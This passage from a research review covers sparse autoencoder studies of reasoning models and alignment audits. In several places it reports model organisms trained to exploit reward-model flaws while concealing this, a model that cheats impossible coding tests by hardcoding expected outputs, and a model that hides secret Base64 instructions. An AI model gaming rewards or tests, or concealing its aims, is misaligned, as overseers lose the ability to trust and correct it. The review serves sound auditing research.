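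Overshooting a basin could explain why R1 stopped giving quick answers when Goodfire raised the feature further. It doesn't explain why the original behaviour came back, unless the later layers happened to pull the activation back to the basin it started from. Finlayson and colleagues studied only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether R1 has such basins.

Reasoning training may still affect steering. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compares the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with the distilled R1 model of the same size and architecture. A direction that controlled cognitive biases in the chat model didn't transfer cleanly to the distilled one. That could be resistance, but training may simply have changed which direction represents those biases.

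If larger models do correct for steering, this could protect them against tampering but also weaken safety measures such as Ember's defence against jailbreaks. The effect in Llama is small so far. Even with the instruction to get back on track, about 85% of steered responses showed no explicit recovery. McKenzie and colleagues haven't tested steering towards harmful content or honesty, where resistance would matter most. A grant from the UK AI Security Institute is funding further work, according to AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*.

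## Did the R1 dictionaries lead to further discoveries about reasoning?

The R1 dictionaries don't seem to have led to any published discovery beyond those in Goodfire's own post. In early December 2026, three web searches and five searches of the preprint server arXiv found no outside study that used them. The searches covered the repository's name (DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37), its dataset's name (r1-collect) and citations of the post under its first author, Dron Hazra. Searches of forums were incomplete and could have missed a small project, and companies may have used the dictionaries privately.

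One paper, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026), cites the post. It repeats the post's two steering observations as general facts about reasoning models, although Goodfire had reported them only for R1.

Other signs of interest are modest too. In June 2026, Goodfire's Hugging Face page showed 21 likes for the R1 dictionaries, compared with 39 and 43 for the two Llama dictionaries. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the R1 files, but it counted 23 recent downloads of the dataset. The Llama dictionaries had only 55 and 64 downloads, yet they appear in later research. For example, *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI auditor features from the 70B dictionary.

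Researchers studied reasoning features without the R1 dictionaries, mostly in small distilled models. One informal study, the forum post *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, applied EleutherAI's dictionary for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to grade-school maths problems and described its findings as preliminary. The most influential method came from a group in Moscow that trained its own dictionary.

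### Finding features through words like "wait"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied the distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Their dictionary has 65,536 features and takes its input from layer 19 of the model's 32 layers. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from the chat collection that Goodfire used for Llama and half from a dataset of reasoning traces written by R1.

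They assumed that certain words mark the moments when a model is reasoning. To find these words, they compared R1's solutions with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, discarded words that are common in books, and chose ten that suggest hesitation or a new line of thought. They then gave every feature a "ReasonScore". With the symbols simplified, it is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{N}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{N}}$$

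Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and $\mu_i^{N}$ is its average everywhere else. Each fraction is the feature's share of all activity in that kind of text. The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\,\log p_i(r)$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the share of the feature's response that belongs to word $r$. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of activity near the ten words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten, $H_i$ is 1 and the score is 0.3 percentage points. If it responds equally to only two, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.07. A feature that responds to a single word scores −0.1.

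Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 features with the highest scores, read examples of each, and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They tried raising each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers tested those nine further, along with one feature that shortened the answers. This table shows three of the ten, with accuracy by majority vote over four answers and the average number of thinking tokens in brackets:

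| Feature raised | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, represents only four more problems solved, 20 instead of 16 out of 30. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high because the researchers picked the features using the same problems. They compared steering only with no steering, not with raising random features by the same amount. They link better performance to longer reasoning, but feature 61104 improved all three scores while making the reasoning slightly shorter.

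They also tested where the features come from. They trained a dictionary on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued training it with R1's reasoning traces, with activations from the distilled model, or with both. They counted a feature as present if the new dictionary had one pointing in nearly the same direction. None of the 46 features was present at the start. Changing only the text produced just 4% of them, and changing only the model produced none. Changing both produced 51% to 60%, depending on which change came first.

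This is some evidence against the idea that the features merely detect words, since the original Llama model had processed the same "wait"s. But Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might have rotated the direction for a word, and a rotated copy would fail the matching test.

### Do the features respond to reasoning or to the words?

ReasonScore can't distinguish features that respond to reasoning from features that respond only to words common in it, because it selects features for being active near particular words. Ma and colleagues built a test to try to separate the two. They ranked features by how much more active they were on reasoning traces than on web text and kept the top 100. For each one, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into web text. If the feature became active there, the words alone were enough to activate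 it.

Some features didn't respond to the inserted words. For up to 20 of these features in each setup, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected and tried to prove that the feature didn't detect reasoning. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature wouldn't activate. It had ten rounds to find three examples of each kind.

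Ma and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Two of the combinations used Galichin and colleagues' own dictionary for the distilled R1 model. The table shows those two and the extremes among the Gemma 3 models:

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Features that responded to inserted words | Remaining features examined | Judged to track reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
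| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Maths | 45 of 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | Maths | 90 of 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Distilled R1 8B, layer 19 | Maths | 77 of 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Distilled R1 8B, layer 19 | General questions | 59 of 100 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini examined 248 features in total, and none passed. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations on reasoning text have two parts, each with a length of about 1. One is a single direction for a word like "wait", and the other varies from passage to passage and spreads over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. If the L1 penalty $\beta$ is 0.4, it shrinks every value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The "wait" value falls to 0.8, but about 95 of the other 100 become zero, and the copy keeps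 only about 1% of that part's squared length. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK dictionaries, which are close in design to Goodfire's maths dictionary for R1. The argument assumes that the varied part has no structure, but a real dictionary could learn a feature for any pattern that recurs.

The experiments are strong evidence against calling a feature "reasoning" just because it is active on reasoning text, but they don't show that dictionaries contain no reasoning features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a word and the reasoning around it. They also chose their 100 candidates by their own ranking, so they didn't specifically test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had picked by hand.

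The standard is also strict. The count of features that responded to inserted words includes those with small effects, and it is based on the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. Only 46 of the distilled model's features showed a large effect on one dataset, and 25 on the other. In the second stage, a determined adversary might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the same procedure on an uncontroversial feature, such as one for French text, would show how much of the zero result comes from the test itself.

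### Steering towards backtracking

A feature that responds to words may still control what a model does next. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore chose features by their effects. They trained dictionaries on the last layers of the distilled 8B model and of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and kept features that directly raise the scores of words typical of a strategy, such as backtracking. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-4o judge whether the model used the strategy more than without steering.

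This two-step search found useful features more often than ReasonScore did. In the distilled model, 61% of its candidates could control a strategy, compared with 33% of ReasonScore's. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 52% and 27%.

They then tested the best backtracking feature on new problems, with three language models voting on whether the steered text showed more backtracking:

| Method | Distilled R1 8B, AIME | Distilled R1 8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, GPQA |
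|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the probability of backtracking words | 30% | 29% | 39% | 40% |
| A direction computed from contrasting examples | 67% | 61% | 55% | 80% |
| A sparse autoencoder feature | 69% | 78% | 78% | 81% |

The first row shows that these features do more than make the model write certain words. In one example, raising the probability of words like "another" made the model write "another value" and continue the same kind of check, while steering with a feature made it look for a different approach. The second row is less favourable to sparse autoencoders, since a direction found without one did almost as well in two of the four comparisons.

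Fang and colleagues also used steering to correct wrong answers. They added "wait" to the end of a failed attempt, let the model continue, and steered it with a strategy chosen by a separate small model. The distilled model corrected 33% of its errors on MATH-500, compared with 21% when they only added "wait". On the harder AIME 2025 problems, it corrected 6% with steering and 1% without.

### What does reasoning training add?

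An ordinary dictionary for a reasoning model mixes what the model learned from reasoning training with everything it knew before. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolate part of the change. They look at the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. At every layer, they keep the original model's MLP and train a small sparse network $T$, the adapter, to supply the difference:

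$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(h) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{original}}(h) + T(h)$$

The main case study compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the distilled R1 model that DeepSeek made from it. The adapter has about 229,000 features across 28 layers. A language model classed only 9% of the features as related to distinctive reasoning behaviour and 37% as related to technical subjects, while 48% looked like features found in any language model.

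Hu, Ward and colleagues then traced why the model writes "wait". After the model correctly worked out that the answer to one competition problem was 70, its most likely next word was "Wait". The adapter features responsible mostly promoted hesitation words directly. "Template" features, which are active on the formatting around the prompt, also contributed. Neither the answer nor any feature for checking it contributed noticeably. Training seems to have made the model hesitate automatically in response to information already in the original model, though that information could include some sign of doubt.

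To test this, they selected 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, together about 2.5% of the total. They removed these from the full adapter, and also added them to a hybrid, which is the reasoning model with all its MLPs replaced by the original ones:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with template features only | 0.2 |
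| Hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 5.5 |

Removing both groups also shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Changing 50,000 random features affected hesitation and length less than changing these 5,623. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its answers, but accuracy fell a little more.

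So in this 7B model, much of the text that looks like careful checking contributes little to the answer, at least on easier problems. The adapters cover only the MLPs, so changes to attention could still matter. Because the model is distilled from R1, it may have learned to write "wait" without acquiring whatever causes R1 to write it.

### Does R1 backtrack when it is unsure?

Goodfire later studied the full R1 again, but without using the dictionaries. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues from Goodfire and Harvard trained probes (small classifiers) to predict R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations partway through the reasoning. These probes combined activations from all the tokens so far. Simple probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, which matters for dictionaries because they also read one token at a time.

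On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict R1's answer almost from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes and a language model reading the text improved together, which suggests that R1 was still working out the answer. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy.

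Boppana and colleagues also asked whether R1 backtracks when it has already settled on an answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU answers, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These answers contained one backtrack per 1,000 steps, compared with three in the rest. When reconsiderations and sudden realisations were included, the rates were 20 and 45 per 1,000 steps. The researchers write that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in answers where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but this is too strong, because the combined rate was still about half as high in the consistently confident answers.

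The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA, and the results changed with the length of the window. R1 may simply reconsider more often on questions that look difficult. That would fit the reflex in the 7B model and wouldn't require R1 to detect a particular mistake.

### What would a fair test of Goodfire's feature involve?

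Goodfire describes backtracking as a behaviour that its dictionary has learned, but gives no error rate for the feature. The later work suggests how to get one. A researcher could collect passages in which the usual words and a real change of approach don't always occur together, as in these invented examples:

| Passage | Feature for backtracking | Feature for the word "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, that fails for n = 3. Let me factor it instead." | Active | Active |
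| "Substitution fails for n = 3. Factoring is the better route." | Active | Inactive |
| "Wait ten minutes, then add the rice." | Inactive | Active |
| "Factoring gives 3 and 5." | Inactive | Inactive |

The second and third rows matter most. A first check wouldn't require R1, because anyone can search Goodfire's databases of examples and count how many lack the usual words. A proper test also needs new passages, including some where the feature is only weakly active. It should include the same measurements for a few undisputed features, to show what a good score looks like. Since the dictionary takes its input from layer 37, a researcher would only need to run the first 37 of R1's 61 layers to get the activations.

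Steering needs a separate test, in which the researcher would raise the feature after R1's usual opening and count how often R1 really changed its approach. The researcher would then compare that count with the counts from raising random features and from simply making words like "wait" more likely. Lowering the feature on hard problems would be just as informative. If R1 wrote "wait" less often but solved as many problems, the feature would control how R1 expresses hesitation. If R1 also stopped recovering from its mistakes, Goodfire's description would look right.

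### Why was there so little follow-up?

For outside researchers, R1's size is the best explanation. Ma and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single 80-gigabyte chip, in about three hours per combination. R1's parameters wouldn't fit on eight such chips, even at one byte per parameter. But once someone has R1 running, using a finished dictionary takes far less computation than training one. Galichin and colleagues computed ReasonScore on 10 million tokens, while Goodfire later collected 3 billion to train a dictionary. Goodfire gives 100 tokens a second as a naive speed for a very large model. At that speed, 10 million tokens would take about 28 hours and 3 billion would take about a year.

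Size can't be the whole explanation, because some published dictionaries for small models also get little use. EleutherAI's page for its 1.5B dictionary showed 13 downloads in a month. Galichin and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both trained their own dictionaries for the distilled 8B model, although Neuronpedia lists a public set from February 2025. Researchers with a new idea often want to choose the layer and the training data themselves, and few could afford to do that with R1.

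The choice of a single layer probably mattered least. Galichin and colleagues also used one layer, at about the same relative depth. Fang and colleagues found few features for reasoning strategies in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, but steering worked well in layers after the 20th of 36. Layer 37 of R1 is proportionally slightly deeper than that. Using one layer would be a serious limit only for work like the adapter study, which follows a behaviour through the whole model.

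Doubts about the method may explain more of Goodfire's own choices. Max Loeffler and Owen Lewis worked on both the R1 dictionaries and *Reasoning Theater*, and they could run the full model, yet the later study used probes. There are other possible reasons for this. A probe suits a question with four possible answers, and the study used a May 2025 version of R1, while the dictionaries, released a month earlier, were trained on the original.

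## Has the Llama dictionary helped to audit models and data?

More people have used the Llama dictionary than the R1 ones, and several of them work on alignment audits. In an audit, investigators look for behaviour that a model's developer may not know about. To test their methods, researchers train a model to behave in a particular way and not to admit it, then see whether an investigator can find the behaviour. Researchers have used the dictionary to find relevant features in these tests, but it has added little to what an automated investigator finds just by talking to the model. It may be more useful for analysing text.

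### Feature 30277

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers roughly as people would. If the reward model has a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly, the chat model can learn to exploit it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit such flaws and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

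Outsiders can't download Claude, so *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the auditing game model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents about 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploit more of the flaws. The model also became more likely to exploit five flaws left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Automated questioning almost never got the finished model to reveal any of this.

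Sheshadri and colleagues then applied Goodfire's dictionary and added up each feature's activation at the assistant token, which marks the start of the model's turn, across all the prompts in their training data. Feature 30277 stood out among the 20 with the highest totals. It was active where the model quoted a country's population in brackets, wrote numbers with needless decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote. Each of these behaviors exploits one of the invented flaws. The feature was also active on the training documents that describe the flaws.

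These behaviours have little in common except the reason the model learned them, so it is striking that they share a feature. In the original Llama, however, feature 30277 is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of technology, and also on text about machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues think the machine learning content may explain why the feature later became associated with reward models.

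They also knew the secret before they looked. An investigator who didn't know it would have to consider 20 features and notice what the new examples had in common for one that was apparently about chemistry and computers. No team played the game with this model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped one. It would also be useful to rank the original Llama's features on the same prompts, to see whether 30277 is near the top there too, and to suppress the feature, to see whether the model stops exploiting the flaws.

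### What can a dictionary of the original model detect?

Goodfire trained its dictionary on the original Llama, but an auditor wants to know what later training added. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The activation of feature $i$ becomes

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i + w_i \cdot \delta)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder and $b_i$ is its bias. The dictionary registers the change only through the last term, $w_i \cdot \delta$.

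In the five-feature dictionary used earlier, the activation (3, 4, 2) gave feature 4 a value of 5. If fine-tuning adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) whenever the model exploits a flaw, feature 4 rises to 6 and the other features stay the same. The auditor can detect this change, but the label still describes what feature 4 meant in the original model. Something like this may have happened to feature 30277.

Suppose the residual stream has a fourth number, which none of the five features reads or writes because it hardly varied in the training text. If fine-tuning uses this number for the new behaviour, none of the five features changes. The whole change goes into the reconstruction error, which is not in the feature list. A smaller change can also disappear if it raises a feature's total but leaves it below zero, since ReLU sets the totals before and after the change to zero.

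The dictionary reads only layer 50, so it could also miss behaviours that come from changes fine-tuning makes to the 30 later layers. Anthropic's dictionary for the original game was trained on the invented documents, so it could have learned features for the flaws themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues take their result as a sign that an audit might not need this extra training. It is only one example, though, and training of this kind may reuse existing directions more often than ordinary training does.

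### Concealment and confession

An independent follow-up used the same model to look for features associated with concealment. The released data includes 3,573 pairs of answers, each with one that hides the model's aim and one that admits it. The follow-up ran each answer through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over the answer's tokens, and encoded the average with Goodfire's dictionary. It then tested whether each of the 65,536 features differed between the two kinds of answer.

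With so many tests, thousands of features would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The follow-up therefore divided the threshold by the number of features:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

It reported that 43 features met this standard and were more active on the concealing answers. (One of its five listed examples has a p-value of about $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which does not meet it.) Feature 53054 tends to be active on praise such as "That's an excellent question", and feature 6725 on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". An auditor could find both kinds of phrase by reading the answers.

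The model was also only reading these answers, not deciding which one to write. To separate the effects of the text from those of training, the follow-up ran the same answers through the original Llama and through two intermediate versions of the model. The table gives the extra activation on concealing answers:

| Feature | Original Llama | After the invented documents | After learning to exploit flaws | Finished model |
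|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 (praise) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock phrases) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

The follow-up concluded that training had introduced some of these differences and amplified others. The results for the praise feature are odd, though, because the difference disappears in the intermediate versions and comes back in the finished model. Every version read the same answers, so a feature that detects praise should give similar results in all four columns.

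The averaging may be the cause. Goodfire trained the dictionary on single tokens, and averaging before the ReLU can give a very different result from averaging after it. Suppose a feature's total before the ReLU is 10 on one token and −1 on each of 19 others. Encoding the tokens separately gives an average activation of 0.5, but encoding their average gives zero, because the average total is −0.45. A small shift in the activations could therefore switch a feature on or off for many answers at once. Repeating the analysis token by token would show whether the result for the 43 features depends on the averaging.

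The difference between the two kinds of answer also vanished when the follow-up included the conversation before each answer, possibly because both answers in a pair share that conversation, which would dilute any difference between them. The follow-up didn't test whether the features could identify concealment in new answers, or whether changing the features would make the model more open.

### AuditBench

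*AuditBench*, from February 2026, tests more directly whether features help people reach the right conclusion. The researchers trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They also made two versions of each model, one more resistant to confessing than the other, for a total of 56 models.

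The investigator is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if any of them is right. With 16 runs per model, each of the 13 configurations gets 896 runs.

For the dictionary tool, the researchers ran each model on 50 general questions and kept the 50 most active features on every token. Another language model removed features about syntax and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The investigator then received the labels of the remaining features.

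| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Goodfire's dictionary | Probably 39% or less (estimate) |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

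*AuditBench* concludes that the dictionary provides "little benefit on any target model type". The paper plots the dictionary's overall score but doesn't state it in the text, so the table gives an estimate based on the results for all five tools that read or change activations. Together, the five average about the same as no tool, because their gains on some types of model nearly cancel their losses on others. Without honesty steering, which did much worse, the other four average roughly 39%, and the dictionary was one of the weaker two of those four.

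The dictionary's best result came from a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. Without a tool, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the dictionary, it did so in 8, after seeing features about AI governance and criticism of governments. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. This model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to choose the tools' settings, including the dictionary's filter, so the result may somewhat overstate the dictionary's usefulness.

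The dictionary might do better if the investigator could look up the features active on a suspicious answer. The tool always returned features from the same 50 questions. Some of the behaviours also appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. General questions are unlikely to trigger this, and none of the tools based on activations helped to find it.

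The list also ranked features by how active they were, not by how much their activity had changed from the original Llama, so features that are always strong in Llama could fill much of the list. Subtracting the original model's activations on the same questions would remove many of these features, but an existing feature with a new meaning would still have its old label.

### From evidence to a correct guess

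The researchers found that some tools produced good evidence without making the investigator more successful, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". They measured the quality of the evidence without an investigator. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output pointed towards it. The second test is easier to pass because clues are easier to recognise when one knows the answer.

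One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results, then presents the code as a full solution. The dictionary gave the investigator a useful clue, a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. To find it, the investigator would have had to guess that something was wrong with how the model handled tests, then give it a problem with no solution.

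*AuditBench* gives two other reasons for the gap. The first is that investigators often don't use a tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never did. The best tool in the table uses the same technique but has another model write up to 100 prompts at a time. The second reason is that tools can distract investigators. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A long list of feature labels could also distract an investigator, because the investigator has to decide which labels matter before knowing what to look for.

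A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might close some of the gap, and the researchers expect tool design to matter less as agents improve. But stronger models don't automatically benefit from dictionaries. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changing a prompt would alter behaviours that no one had deliberately trained into a model. Opus predicted no better with a sparse autoencoder than from the conversation alone, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. The study used dictionaries for Qwen and Gemma models, not Goodfire's, and Opus could read activations but not change them.

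The training method for the hidden behaviour affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all configurations, the investigator succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even these models may be easier to audit than a real one, since each had a single behaviour added through narrow training.

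A later paper, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned Llama describe what it has learned when asked. With this adapter, the investigator succeeded on 59% of runs, compared with 44% for the best activation-based tool. That comparison used an earlier round of results. *AuditBench* has since retrained some of the models to fix a data error, and in its new results, having the model continue raw text reaches 58.0%, almost the same as the adapter.

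Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the model in which feature 30277 turned up. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the 52 flaws, compared with 2 without it, but never described itself as trying to please a reward model. Feature 30277 may partly represent this common aim, because it is active on so many of the flaws. An investigator could use the adapter to list odd habits, then check which features they share.

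### Secret instructions

The dictionary helped more in a narrower task, where the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. A prompt might contain an ordinary question and a coded instruction to reply in Polish. The model would answer in Polish but refuse to reveal the instruction. The researchers chose Llama partly because it had a public dictionary, and they cite Goodfire's release.

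To select features for the auditor, they gave each feature $f$ a score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \times \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens, and $d_f$ is the share of all tokens on which it is active. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 2 and is active on half of all tokens, while another has an average of 0.5 and is active on one token in 1,000. With natural logarithms, the first scores 1.4 and the second 3.5. The rarer feature ranks higher despite its lower average activation, so the score helps to keep generic features off the list.

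The auditor was Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64. It read the labels of the selected features and made five guesses at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each guess was, and only the best one counted. Feature labels generally helped the auditor across the study's three kinds of secret, two of which used a Gemma model and a different dictionary. Lists of individual tokens read from the activations helped more. Labels tend to be broad, whereas a token such as "Polish" can reveal the answer.

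Methods that didn't look inside the model worked best. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer, or had the model write the user's next message, the auditor uncovered the coded instruction more than 90% of the time.

To check that the useful information came from the secret training, the researchers also took the same information from the original Llama. For the other two secrets, it didn't help the auditor or made it worse. For the coded instructions it helped slightly, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64. This may have been a favourable case for Goodfire's dictionary, because the model already had a concept for "reply in Polish" and the training only had to change when the model used it.

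### Auditing text instead of models

A dictionary can also help to audit a model without using that model's activations. Jiang and colleagues ran other models' answers through the original Llama and used the dictionary to list the features active in each answer. Comparing such lists for two collections of text suggests how the collections differ. If a feature labelled "asks for clarification" were active in 30% of one model's answers and 5% of another's, a researcher could check whether the first model does ask for clarification more often.

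This avoids the problem with fine-tuned models, because the dictionary is always applied to the model it was trained on. It also works for proprietary models, since it requires only their text. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. Their method found larger differences than a language model asked to find them, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. They also used it on training data and found phrases that the open model Tulu 3 had learned as triggers for particular responses.

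The method can find only differences that show up in the text and that the dictionary has a feature for. It wouldn't reveal what a model was concealing if its answers looked normal. But many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* show up in ordinary answers. An auditor could run those answers and the original Llama's through the dictionary and compare the results, an option the benchmark's investigator didn't have.

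## What do features labelled as deception reveal?

A feature that is active whenever a model is lying would be very useful to an auditor. Goodfire's Llama dictionary has many features with labels about deception. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) of AE Studio found that suppressing some of these features made Llama 3.3 70B claim to be conscious far more often, while amplifying them made it deny this. They took the result as a sign that Llama's denials might be less sincere than its claims. The features clearly change Llama's answers, but there is little evidence that they do so by making it more or less honest.

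### Steering Llama's answers about consciousness

Berg and colleagues first told Llama to "focus on any focus itself", to keep feeding its output back into its input, and to avoid abstract explanations. This prompt doesn't mention consciousness. After Llama responded, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", and told it to answer as honestly and directly as possible. They had already tried the same first prompt on seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by a more open question. Those models reported some kind of experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Without the first prompt, they almost never did, except for Claude 4 Opus.

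For the steering experiment, they chose six features from Goodfire's service with labels about deception or roleplay. They changed one feature at a time, from −0.6 to +0.6 on Ember's scale, with ten random seeds per setting. Berg and colleagues give the results for each feature on their project page. The table shows how often Llama said it was conscious:

| Feature label | −0.6 | −0.3 | Unsteered | +0.6 |
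|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
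| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

They also suppressed or amplified two to four of these features at once, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified.

That gap is too large to be due to chance. The comparison with unsteered Llama is less certain. Its 30% rate is the same for all six features, so it probably comes from a single set of ten answers, and three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Suppression almost certainly raises the rate, but amplification might lower it only a little.

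### From a label to a hidden belief

Berg and colleagues reasoned that if Llama's claims of consciousness were roleplay, amplifying the deception and roleplay features should make those claims more frequent. The claims became less frequent, so they suggest that models "may be roleplaying their denials". The Cognitive Revolution gave its podcast interview with Berg a stronger title, *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*.

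The failed prediction depended on the assumptions that the claims are roleplay and that the features do what their labels describe. Either assumption could be wrong. A feature might get the label "Acts of deception and dishonesty" because it is active on stories about con artists, and raising it might make Llama write about lying without making it lie.

One of the six labels, "concealing artificial nature", fits its feature's effect particularly badly. Raising a feature that stood for this should make Llama hide that it is a machine. Instead, Llama stopped claiming to be conscious, and when Berg and colleagues amplified several features together, it often described itself as a machine or a program. This is evidence against the labels at least as much as against the roleplay explanation.

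The features labelled as deception also had weaker effects than those labelled as roleplay or pretending. Averaged over strengths from −0.6 to −0.3, the three deception features raised the rate of claims to 69%, while the three roleplay or pretending features raised it to 88%. So even if the labels are accurate, the result has more to do with roleplay than with deception.

### Do these features control lying?

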